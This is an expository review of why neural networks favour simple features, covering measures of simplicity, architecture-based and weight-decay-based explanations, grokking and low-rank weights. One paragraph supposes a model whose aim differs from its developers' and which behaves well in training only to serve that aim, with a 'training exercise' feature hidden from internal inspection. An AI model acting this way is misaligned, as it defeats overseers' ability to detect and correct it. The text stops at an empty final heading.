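# How Training Objectives Bias Neural Networks Towards Simple or Complex Internal Features

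## What makes a learned feature simple or complex

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a label, through many small arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the numbers that govern those steps, called weights, until the outputs are good. As its weights change, the network learns to compute features, which are properties of the input, such as "the object is red", that it can use to produce the output. Often several features would work equally well on the training data, so the data don't determine which ones the network learns. Researchers have proposed rival explanations of why a network learns one feature rather than another, and most of them depend on how simple the feature is.

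Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built a small case of this kind from pictures of plain objects on a black background, labelled so that either colour or shape alone was enough to predict the label. For example, every red object in the training set might be a square, every green one an ellipse and every blue one a triangle. A network could then label every training picture correctly using only colour or only shape. The training objective, meaning the quantity that training pushes up or down, is here the prediction error. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close variant, which reduces this error by adjusting the weights in small steps computed from random batches of data. Both rules bring the error to zero, so the error does not distinguish between them.

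To find out which rule the networks had learned, the researchers tested them on pictures that broke the pairing, such as a red triangle. In a version with four cues (colour, shape, size and orientation), all three kinds of network tested answered according to colour almost every time. For two of them, accuracy on shape was 33%, which is chance for three labels. When ranked by how much the networks relied on them, the cues came in much the same order across ten different random starts.

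A learner's inductive bias is its preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards solutions that are simple by some stated measure. The bias may come from the network's architecture, from SGD, or from a regulariser, which is anything added to training that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero at each step, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, are both regularisers. A shortcut is a simple feature that predicts the label in training but fails when conditions change, such as colour when the real task is to recognise shapes.

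### Five measures of simplicity

Under that definition, whether a feature counts as simple depends heavily on the measure used. Scimeca and colleagues estimated two measures for their cues, description length and the share of weight settings. For frequency, sensitivity and rank, the ordering of colour and shape given here is deduced from the definitions.

Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a model, or a model together with its errors. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the total as L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x), where L(p) is the length of the model p and the sum is the number of bits needed to correct its predictions of each label y from each input x. When colour and shape both predict the labels perfectly, the sum is zero for each, and the totals differ only in L(p). The ideal value of L(p) is the Kolmogorov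 complexity, the length of the shortest program that implements the model, but no algorithm can compute this in general, so researchers use substitutes. Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network in one family that could learn each cue with under 1% training error. Colour required about 1,200 parameters and shape about 17,600. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), listed a function's outputs as a string and compressed it. Marty and colleagues added up the excess error a network makes while learning a feature, so a feature counts as simple if the network can learn it from a few examples.

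Learning speed is a nearly circular measure of simplicity, because if "simple" just means "quickly learned", the finding that networks learn simple features first is true by definition. Marty and colleagues avoid this by measuring each feature's simplicity separately and then predicting which one a network will use when several are present, as they did with coloured digits.

Frequency measures how rapidly a function's output rises and falls as its input changes. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) breaks the function into waves and averages their frequencies k, weighting each by the wave's size f̃(k): Σ k·f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k). It does the same with polynomials, using the order of each term in place of its frequency. A colour rule can add up the red, green and blue in a picture and compare the totals. If a red object gradually turns green, the rule's answer switches once. A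 shape rule depends on how the pixels are arranged relative to one another, and no single weighted sum of pixels can identify squares wherever they appear. The shape rule therefore needs higher-order terms, so colour is again the simpler feature.

Sensitivity has its cleanest definition for functions of bits. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, define it as I[f] = Σᵢ Pr(f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)), the expected number of input bits whose flip would change the output. The analogous test for images is to alter one pixel at a time. Colour is less sensitive than shape by this test, because repainting a pixel barely changes the total amount of red, while removing a few pixels from the corners of a square starts to make it rounder.

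Rank is the number of independent directions in which a layer's outputs vary. A network's internal activity is a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions, and a layer of weights has low rank if its outputs fill only a few of those dimensions. *Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization* (2025) uses effective rank, a graded measure that also reflects how evenly the variation is spread across directions. If three of a layer's hundred directions account for nearly all the variation, its effective rank is not far above three. A colour rule can rely on three totals, which need only three directions. A shape rule depends on edges and corners at many positions, which take up more directions in the early layers, even if the final layer needs few. Studies differ in where they look for low rank. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*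 (2023) finds it in the weights, whereas much earlier work had found it in the activity.

One measure of a function's simplicity is the share of weight settings that produce it. When weights are drawn at random many times, some functions appear far more often than others. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued that the probability of a function f satisfies p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is its approximate description length and a and b are constants. Each extra bit of description length therefore lowers the upper bound on the probability by a fixed factor. Scimeca and colleagues could not count settings directly, so they started from weights that gave a pure colour rule, shifted them by a random amount and trained the network again. Even after large shifts, the network returned to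 the colour rule. When they started from a pure shape rule, larger shifts increasingly led to the colour rule too. Rank may also be related to this measure. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) credits Huh and colleagues (2021) with the conjecture that deep networks favour low-rank solutions because these take up more of the space of weights as depth grows.

### Where the measures disagree

All five rank colour as simpler than shape, but they do not always agree. The standard counterexample is parity, the rule that outputs 1 when the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. It can be stated in one line, however long the string is. Yet flipping any bit changes the answer, so parity has the highest possible sensitivity, as *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) points out. On three-bit strings, parity has a sensitivity of 3, compared with 1.5 for a majority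 vote and 1 for the rule "copy the first bit".

Sensitivity and description length disagree more on longer strings. A lookup table filled in by coin tosses for every string of 20 bits takes about a million bits to write down. Its sensitivity is about 10, since flipping any one bit changes the answer half the time. Parity on the same strings has a sensitivity of 20, which makes it twice as complex as the random table by that measure, even though it is one of the simplest rules by description length. In practice, parity is hard for networks to learn. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, uses parity over a hidden half of the input bits because lengthening the string makes the feature harder to learn without changing its predictivity, the fraction of labels it gets right. This is consistent with the bound of Valle-Pérez and colleagues, which only sets an upper limit on how common a function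 is among random weights. A function with a long description must be rare, but one with a short description may be rare too.

Two measures of simplicity also disagree, though more mildly, in the experiment with coloured shapes. Size is a simpler cue than shape by parameter count (4,600 versus 17,600), but shape is simpler by the test of shifting the weights and retraining, because its solutions occupy a larger region of weight space. The one network that used more than colour relied more on size than on shape, which matches the parameter count.

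Paren argues that the measures all reflect the information needed to describe a function and will usually agree outside specially constructed cases. Consistent with this, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues found that frequency, polynomial order and compressibility were closely correlated across networks with random weights, and *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that sensitivity correlates with several other measures. For one family of networks, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that the smallest total size of weights able to produce a long string grows in proportion to K/log₂K, where K is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. However, this result concerns the smallest weights that can produce the string, and training may not find them.

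In trained networks, measures of simplicity can disagree. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, trained an image classifier under 27 different settings and compared measures of the weights with a measure of the function, the effective degree. To compute the effective degree, they fit polynomials to the network's output along straight lines between pairs of inputs and add up the orders of the terms, each weighted by its coefficient. Networks with a higher effective degree tended to lose more accuracy between training and test data, as one would expect if complex functions generalise worse. Networks with larger weights overall tended to lose less, so judging simplicity by small weights would have ranked these networks roughly backwards.

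### Learned, strongly represented, readable

Discussions of simplicity often fail to distinguish whether a network has learned a feature, how strongly its internal activity represents that feature, and whether a person can read the feature from that activity. The test with red triangles shows only what the network uses to answer.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to report two properties of a string of bits, one easy (a weighted sum) and one hard (highly nonlinear). The network got both right on every string in a held-out test set, so it had learned both. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard one about 5%, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues recount in *Representation biases* (2025).

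Features learned early take up more of the network's activity, which explains part of the gap between easy and hard features. The rest arises because a network can compute a hard feature in more than one way. For example, it can compute "X or Y but not both" as "X or Y, and not both together" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". Each method leaves different traces in the activity, and a network that mixes them divides the feature's signal among those traces. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted every such trace, the gap closed.

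How easily a feature can be read depends on the analysis tool as well as the network. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most, shows clusters for the easy feature and almost nothing for the hard one. The network's last layer recovers the hard feature with a simple linear rule, so a linear probe (a linear classifier trained to read a property from internal activity) could recover it too, if a researcher knew to look for it. Inspecting units one at a time can also mislead, because most units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called a polysemantic neuron. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

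The ambiguity between colour and shape also arises for motives. One model might have the aim its developers intended, while another has a different aim and behaves well in training only because good behaviour serves that aim. If their outputs agree on every training example, the training objective cannot distinguish them, and inductive bias determines which one training produces. Whether a simplicity bias helps or hurts then depends on which of the two is simpler, and by which measure. Inspecting a model's internals may not reveal its aim, because a feature such as "this is a training exercise" could influence behaviour while accounting for very little of the activity, and an inspection of the strongest directions would miss it. The comparison with colour and shape is limited because the measures described here apply to functions of pixels and bits, and it is far less clear how to count the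 bits in a goal.

### What researchers dispute

It is still unclear whether simplicity is one property or several. Paren expects the measures to converge in practice, while Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) describe the notions in use as "inequivalent" in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*. Paren is probably right about ordinary image features. But rules that resemble parity are short to state and sensitive to every detail of the input, so whether they count as simple depends on the measure.

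Researchers also disagree about whether the bias is good. The older view held that it explains why networks generalise at all. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in its boundary between classes, and found networks that relied on the simplest feature even when more complex ones predicted the label better. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, concluded that the usual bias is close to ideal for classifying images but hurts performance on many spreadsheet-like datasets and on tasks that require predicting a number.

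The longest-running dispute is over where the bias comes from. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues found it in networks with random weights, before any training, and traced it to components of the architecture. Das and colleagues ask how much of what is present at the start survives training. In one of their setups, networks trained with slow SGD all fitted more than 99.5% of the training data, but their test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending only on the size of their random starting weights. The difference disappeared with a standard, well-tuned training recipe that included weight decay.

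## The view that the architecture sets the bias

One explanation of simplicity bias is that it comes from the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and the arithmetic that each unit performs) and exists before training starts. On this view, far more settings of the weights produce any given simple function than any given complex one, so training usually ends at a simple function that fits the data. The optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights, then matters little as long as it finds a fit.

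### From weights to functions

An architecture maps each setting of the weights to a function f that the network computes. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's outputs. The probability of getting f from randomly drawn weights, written P(f), is the share of weight settings that compute f.

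The bound of Valle-Pérez and colleagues applies a general result from information theory to this map:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

Here ≲ means "approximately at most", and K(f) is the approximate description length of f, usually estimated with a compression algorithm. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. The constant a sets how steeply the limit falls as descriptions get longer, and b moves the whole limit up or down. If a is 1, ten more bits of description lower the limit by a factor of about a thousand.

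The bound holds because any common function has a short description. Someone who knows the map can work out how often it produces each function and give the most common functions the shortest code words. A function with probability P(f) then needs only about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, plus the bits that describe the map. So a function that needs many bits cannot be common. This argument requires the map to have a short description. A neural network's map does, because a short program can read in the weights and run the network on every input. The map must also be nonlinear and have many more weight settings than functions. It must not produce mostly pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, because a compression algorithm would wrongly rate these as complex.

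The bound gives the direction of any bias but does not prove that networks have one, because a map that produced every function equally often would also satisfy it. Researchers therefore had to test by experiment whether networks favour simple functions.

### Functions of seven inputs

Valle-Pérez and colleagues counted functions directly in a very small network that takes seven bits as input, passes them through two layers of 40 units, and returns one bit. Seven bits can form 2⁷ = 128 inputs, so each function can be written as a table of 128 rows with a 0 or a 1 in each. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such tables, and the network can compute almost all of them.

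The researchers sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and recorded the table each produced. Some tables appeared many times, although the chance of seeing any table twice would be less than one in 10¹⁸ if all tables were equally likely. The tables' frequencies closely followed the formula P(r) = 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), where r is a table's rank from most to least common. By this formula, the most common table appears in about 1.1% of draws and the hundredth most common in about 0.01%.

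To estimate complexity, they wrote each table as a string of 128 bits and counted the distinct "words" that a compression algorithm needed to rebuild it. Every high-probability table had low complexity. Other measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the table, gave a similar pattern. The distribution of the random weights barely affected the frequencies, but going from two hidden layers to five or eight shifted the sampled functions towards lower complexity, as one would expect if the architecture sets the bias.

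These results show that each simple function is more likely than each complex one, but *a brief note on simplicity bias* points out that a random network may still usually compute a complex function. If the formula for the frequencies holds for all tables, the million most common tables account for only about 16% of random networks. The rest of the probability is spread over an enormous number of very rare tables. Training will therefore favor simple functions only if their individual advantage outweighs the much larger number of complex functions that fit the same data.

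### Insensitivity to small changes

Nobody can count the functions of a large network in this way, but a theorem covers very wide ones. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) considered networks with random weights that assign one of two labels to a string of n bits. The units are ReLUs, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. They proved that, for long strings, the nearest string with the other label differs on average in at least √(n / (2π ln n)) bits, which is about 5 bits for a string of 1,000 bits and about 13 for a string of 10,000. For a function picked at random from all possible tables, the nearest such string is one bit away.

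The contrast is larger when the bits flip in random order. A random table changes its label after two flips on average. For a random network, the average grows in proportion to the string length n. In simulations it was about n/3, or some 330 flips for a string of 1,000 bits.

A rough calculation shows why flipping a few input bits usually does not change a random network's label. The network computes a number whose sign gives the label. Let Q be the variance of this number across random networks. Each bit is only one of n inputs, so flipping it shifts the number by a random amount with a variance of at most about 4Q/n. If the shifts are independent, h flips produce a variance of at most about 4hQ/n, which does not reach Q until h is about n/4. With fewer flips, the number usually keeps its sign.

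This theorem is about sensitivity, not description length. It implies that parity is exponentially rare among random networks even though it has a short description, so architectures of this kind don't favour every function that is short to describe. The low sensitivity also seems to persist to some extent after training. In networks trained on handwritten digits, De Palma and colleagues found that the distance to the nearest differently labelled input still grew with n in the same way.

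### SGD compared with random sampling

A bias among random weights matters only if trained networks share it. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by comparing two probabilities. The first, P_SGD(f|S), is the chance that SGD ends at function f after fitting a training set S. The second, P_B(f|S), is the chance of getting f by drawing weights at random and keeping only the settings that fit S. For any function that fits, Bayes' rule gives

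P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. The data rule out some functions but leave the relative odds of the others exactly as they were before training.

To estimate the first probability, the researchers trained a network up to a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. They identified each resulting function by its labels on 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. Almost no random setting of the weights fits thousands of images, so they approximated the second probability with a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of infinitely wide networks.

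The same few tens of these functions made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and random sampling, and their two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. The two probabilities also correlated strongly for other architectures, including networks that classified film reviews and pictures of clothing.

Proponents of this view explain the bias by arguing that some functions occupy a far larger region of weight space than others. SGD follows the slope of the error rather than sampling weights at random, but more starting points will usually lead to a larger region. If the regions differ in size by many orders of magnitude, the details of SGD's path make little difference to which function it finds.

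The paper's full title includes "Well, almost" because the agreement is only approximate. With Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, average test error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 images to 2.67% with batches of 512. Making the steps four times larger reduced it to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues treat such effects as second-order, meaning that they matter for tuning a network but don't explain why networks generalise at all.

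The two methods differed more when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels, so that no simple function could fit the data. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the probability under random sampling, but only 24.3% under the optimiser. Average test error was 5.8% for sampling and 13.4% for the optimiser. The match between the methods therefore depends on the data having a simple solution that is much more probable than the alternatives.

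The comparison also provides little evidence about which of two equally predictive features a network will learn. Two networks count as the same function if they give the same labels on the test images, so one that relied on colour and one that relied on shape would count as identical unless some test images paired colour and shape differently. The experiment is still good evidence that the architecture accounts for most of ordinary generalisation in small classification tasks.

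### Changing the activation function

If the architecture sets the bias, changing the architecture should change the bias, even when the optimiser stays the same. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by Teney and colleagues tested this by changing the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. They replaced ReLU, a common choice, with an adjustable curve made of about 50 points joined by straight lines, which they trained in two nested loops. The inner loop trained a new network with the curve fixed, and the outer loop then adjusted the curve to reduce that network's error on separate data. This produced a curve for each task that they could reuse in new networks.

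They measured a network's complexity by its total variation, which adds up every rise and fall in the output along a straight line between two training inputs. Several kinds of task benefited from curves that led to more complex functions:

- **Predicting a number.** The networks saw the same images as in the classification tests but had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. The learned curves improved accuracy, and the more complex networks tended to be more accurate.
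- **Spreadsheet-like data.** On 16 datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data by a series of yes-or-no questions. The learned curves closed this gap. The best level of complexity varied, and on some datasets simple functions did best.
- **Arithmetic with remainders.** Networks learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder about ten times faster than with ReLU. One curve trained on 22 arithmetic tasks together reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

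Learned activation functions also changed which cue networks relied on in composite images that contained two. They improved ordinary image classification very little. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth version that closely resembles GeLU, which was already widely used. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers had found a nearly optimal function for these tasks by trial and error.

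Some older activation functions can weaken the bias too. De Palma and colleagues note that with tanh, an S-shaped function, the distance from an input to the nearest differently labelled input can shrink exponentially as layers are added, for some sizes of random weights. Mingard and colleagues cite work by Yang and Salman (2019) in which the bias starts to disappear in deep tanh networks with large random weights, although practitioners don't typically use such settings.

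These results support the claim that the architecture can control the bias. They also mean that simplicity bias comes from particular design choices and is not a general property of neural networks. The activation function affects more than complexity, however. On photographs of house numbers, ReLU networks and networks with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same level of complexity.

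### How much of the starting point survives training

When Das and colleagues trained image classifiers using SGD with small steps, test accuracy depended heavily on the size of the random starting weights. Accuracy differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst starting sizes, and training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed this gap. The gap was 4.3 points with Adam at the same initial step size, and 0.3 points with SGD when they used larger steps and added a penalty on large weights.

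The number of passes through the data is therefore a poor guide to how much of the starting point remains. For the weight penalty, Das and colleagues propose measuring training by λ Σ ηₖ, where λ is the strength of the penalty and ηₖ is the size of step k. They give similar sums for the noise in SGD and for adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

These results are hard to explain by the share of weight settings alone. The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, so multiplying the starting weights by a constant should barely change what an untrained network computes. The functions available at the start, and their relative odds, should therefore be nearly the same whatever the size of the starting weights. Yet slow SGD reached functions with very different accuracy, so the way the optimiser moves through the weights must also matter. This is compatible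 with the close match that Mingard and colleagues found on an easy task, since they expected that the optimiser might have more influence where networks make more errors.

Other aspects of the starting weights may have longer-lasting effects than their size. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that transformers, the architecture behind large language models, favour some next words over others even before training. Enough of this preference survives extensive training to distinguish models that differ only in their random starting weights. However, this is not evidence that a preference for simple features would also last.

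### The same functions, learned differently

Two networks that can compute exactly the same functions can still learn differently. One example is attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. One matrix of weights, the query-key matrix, determines how much each word draws on every other word, and another determines what information passes between them. A designer can train each matrix directly or as the product of two other matrices, called factors. If the factors are large enough, their product can equal any single matrix, so both versions can compute the same functions. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) finds that using factors makes attention concentrate more sharply, and that speeding up learning in the query-key matrix has a similar effect.

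Two networks can start out computing the same function but learn at different speeds, and knowing how many weight settings produce each function would not reveal this difference. Suppose a network uses a weight w, and training adjusts two factors u and v whose product is w. A small gradient step of size η changes w by about −η(u² + v²)L′(w), where L′(w) is the slope of the error, so the effective step size for w grows with u² + v². If u = 1 and v = 0.01, then w = 0.01 and u² + v² is about 1. If u and v are both 0.1, w is again 0.01, but u² + v² is 0.02. As a result, w initially changes about fifty times faster in the first network.

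Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) offer a rival account in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, tracing the bias to the path that training takes. They call a solution simple if it needs few hidden units. Training proceeds in stages. It slows down near a saddle, a point where the error is flat but not at its lowest, then moves on to a solution that uses more units. The theory covers fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. It also predicts that the kind of simplicity depends on what causes the stages, with the data leading to low-rank weights and the starting weights leading to sparse ones, most of them near zero.

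## The view that weight penalties set the bias

A penalty on large weights keeps changing a network even after the network has fitted its training data. Some solutions that fit the data need smaller weights than others, and the penalty moves training towards those. On this view, the penalty largely determines which features the network keeps.

When Das and colleagues trained image classifiers with larger SGD steps alone, test accuracy still differed by 23.8 percentage points between the best and worst sizes of starting weights. The gap nearly closed only when they added a weight penalty. A penalty can therefore largely override the effect of the starting weights' size, but this result alone doesn't show that it favours simple features.

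### How weight decay works

Weight decay is the most common penalty. Language models usually train with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that changes each weight θ in two parts:

θ′ = θ − γg

θ_new = θ′ − γλθ

Here γ is the step size, g is the slope of the error after Adam's rescaling, and λ is the strength of the decay. The first part reduces the error, and the second moves the weight towards zero by a fixed fraction of its size. If γ is 0.001 and λ is 0.1, a weight that doesn't affect the error loses one ten-thousandth of its value at each step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps. A useful weight settles where the two parts cancel.

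With plain SGD, weight decay is the same as adding (λ/2)θ² to the training objective for every weight θ, because the slope of that term is λθ. AdamW is harder to analyse, but *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, it has the same stationary points as training with a squared penalty with a different λ.

### Why two layers remove weak features

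A weight matrix can be written as a set of independent channels, each of which detects one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output. A channel's strength is called its singular value, and the matrix's rank is the number of channels with nonzero strength. Suppose a linear network has uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, fitting the data requires three channels with strengths of 3, 1 and 0.2, and λ is 0.5.

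With one layer, training picks a strength w for each channel that minimises ½(w − s)² + (λ/2)w², where s is the strength that best fits the data. The minimum is at w = s/(1 + λ). With λ = 1/2, every channel shrinks by a third, and none of the three falls to zero.

With two layers, the network computes W = AB, and weight decay acts on A and B separately. A single channel then has strength w = ab and costs (λ/2)(a² + b²). Because (|a| − |b|)² is never negative, (a² + b²)/2 is at least |ab|, and the two are equal when a and b have the same size. The cheapest way to build a channel of strength w therefore costs λ|w|. The same holds for the whole matrix:

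min (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) = λ Σ σᵢ

The minimum is over all pairs of matrices A and B with AB = W, ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared weights in A, and the σᵢ are the singular values of W. Their sum is called the nuclear norm. Training now minimises ½(w − s)² + λ|w| for each channel, which gives w = s − λ if s is larger than λ and w = 0 otherwise.

| | Strong channel | Medium channel | Weak channel |
|---|---|---|---|
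| Strength in the data | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| One layer with decay | 2 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Two layers with decay | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With one layer, the weight penalty pulls a channel of strength w towards zero with a force of λw, which fades as w shrinks and so never removes the channel completely. With two layers, the force stays at λ however small the channel becomes. The weakest feature disappears because λ is 0.5 and the data pull its channel upwards with a force of at most 0.2. With three layers, the same reasoning gives a penalty proportional to |w|^(2/3), and the pull towards zero gets stronger as the channel weakens.

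Kobayashi and colleagues prove that this equivalence extends beyond the simple linear example to any smooth measure of error. Training with decay on A and B can settle on the same solutions as training with a nuclear-norm penalty on W, up to the maximum rank that A and B allow. In an idealised form of training with very small steps, the two penalties converge to each other exponentially fast, so the pressure towards low rank starts long before training ends. This matters for transformers because each attention layer contains two such products, the query-key matrix and a second matrix that determines what information passes between words.

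In this calculation, a channel's strength is how strongly an input pattern is associated with an output pattern in the data. Weight decay in two layers therefore removes features that explain little of the output, whether they are simple or complicated.

### L1 penalties

An L1 penalty adds λ|w| for each weight. It pulls every weight towards zero with constant force, so it favours solutions with few non-zero weights, whereas weight decay on a product favours few channels. These preferences can conflict, as with two three-by-three matrices, one with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the other with 0.577 in every entry. The squared weights of each matrix add up to 3, so a one-layer squared penalty does not distinguish them. The nuclear norm is lower for the uniform matrix, which has a single channel (1.73 against 3), while the L1 norm is lower for the diagonal matrix (3 against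 5.2).

The penalties also differ when two features predict the label equally well. Both favour the feature that needs less weight, but only L1 discards the other. Suppose the second feature is twice as large as the first in the network's input, and the network must produce w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The sum of squared weights is smallest when w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4, so the network uses both features but gets 80% of its output from the second. The L1 total is smallest when w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.5, so the network ignores the first feature.

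### Grokking

The best-known evidence that penalties determine which solution a network learns comes from a delay in learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of arithmetic-like operations, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. Some networks memorised their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, then reached perfect accuracy on new examples after much more training. The researchers called this grokking. The networks fitted the training data before they generalised, so the fit alone cannot explain the change.

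Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed in *Omnigrok* that the weight norm, a measure of the total size of the weights, explains grokking. As the norm grows, training error typically falls and stays low (an L shape), while test error falls and then rises again (a U shape). A network with large weights can therefore fit the training data while its test error is still high, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until test error is low. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

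Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explained why the general rule might need a smaller weight norm. They considered two mechanisms inside a network, one that memorises examples and one that computes the rule. Once a network answers correctly, it can still reduce its loss by making its outputs larger, which takes larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training gradually favours the mechanism that produces large outputs from a small norm. A memorising mechanism has to store every example, so the norm it needs grows with the training set, while the norm needed to compute the rule stays the same.

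On this account, grokking happens if the rule needs less norm than memorising but takes longer to learn. In a simulation, test error never fell when the researchers made the rule need more norm, and the delay disappeared when both mechanisms were equally quick to learn. The account also predicts a critical size of training set, below which memorising needs less norm than the rule. Varma and colleagues confirmed this when a network that had already generalised went back to memorising after further training on a much smaller set. Near the critical size, one network stalled at 83% accuracy on new examples.

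### What later work changed

Later experiments confirmed that the strength of the weight decay strongly affects whether and how quickly networks generalise. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten training runs at each of eight strengths. No run generalised at a strength of 0.001 or 0.01. Every run generalised at strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, and the average time to do so fell from 12,700 steps at 0.1 to 2,100 at 1.0. Only three of the ten runs generalised at 2.0, and none did at 5.0.

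The norm itself plays a more limited role than the early papers suggested. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five networks of the same width generalised at similar norms, which seemed to support the idea of a threshold norm for generalisation. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm constant. The networks generalised at each chosen norm, but took longer at higher ones. Within 15% of the norm at which a network would normally generalise, the time to generalise grew roughly as e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the held norm divided by the normal one. Raising the norm by a tenth of its normal value therefore about doubled that time.

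So in these small networks, the weight norm controls when generalisation happens but not whether it happens. Its effect on timing changes in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales activity and so separates the size of the weights from what the network computes.

Grokking can also occur without weight decay. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites Kumar and colleagues (2023), whose networks learned modular addition while their weight norm was rising. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with an L1 or nuclear-norm penalty and still observed grokking. With the L1 penalty, the sum of squared weights rose even though the network generalised.

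Notsawo and colleagues also proved more generally that, under certain conditions on the starting point, a network trained with a weak penalty first fits the data near where it started. The penalty then slowly moves the network towards the solution with the smallest penalty among those that fit the data, over a time proportional to 1/(αβ), where α is the step size and β is the strength of the penalty. Whether that solution generalises depends on the task. When the true rule was linear and used only a few of the inputs, gradient descent recovered it with an L1 penalty but not with a squared penalty alone, whatever the size of the starting weights.

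This is good evidence that penalties can select among solutions that fit equally well. It also means a small squared norm doesn't itself make a solution general. A penalty helps when the right solution happens to score well on it, and some networks find that solution without any explicit penalty.

### Singular values in larger networks

Experiments on grokking use tiny networks, but the pressure towards low rank also appears elsewhere. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes experiments first published in 2024, tracked the singular values of nearly every weight matrix in networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. In all four, the largest singular values grew disproportionately, and the effective rank of most matrices fell during training. Setting the smaller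 half of the singular values to zero in every matrix except the last barely changed performance.

Yunis then trained each network at four strengths of weight decay, from 0 to 0.1 for the image classifier and from 0 to 10 for the others. Stronger decay produced lower rank. Moderate decay could improve performance on new data, but at the highest strengths the weights collapsed towards zero and the networks performed badly. The strength at which this happened varied with the architecture and task. Yunis suggests that language may need a higher rank than sorting images into ten classes, because a language model has to memorise facts about many rare words.

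Weight decay was not the only cause of low rank; the data can evidently push towards it too. When Yunis trained a small transformer on 90% of all possible sums in modular addition, the network found a low-rank solution from the start without weight decay. With less data, it generalised only with weight decay, and its rank dropped at the moment it generalised.

Kobayashi and colleagues looked for the effect in language models with 125 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Stronger weight decay on the attention layers reduced the rank of both matrix products, but perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was lowest at an intermediate decay. With decay of 0.25 on the other layers, perplexity was 11.63 with no decay on attention, 11.52 with decay of 0.1 and 11.58 with 0.25. In the released weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the paired matrices had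 nearly equal norms, which is the balance between a and b at which weight decay acts as a nuclear-norm penalty.

### Stronger decay in language models

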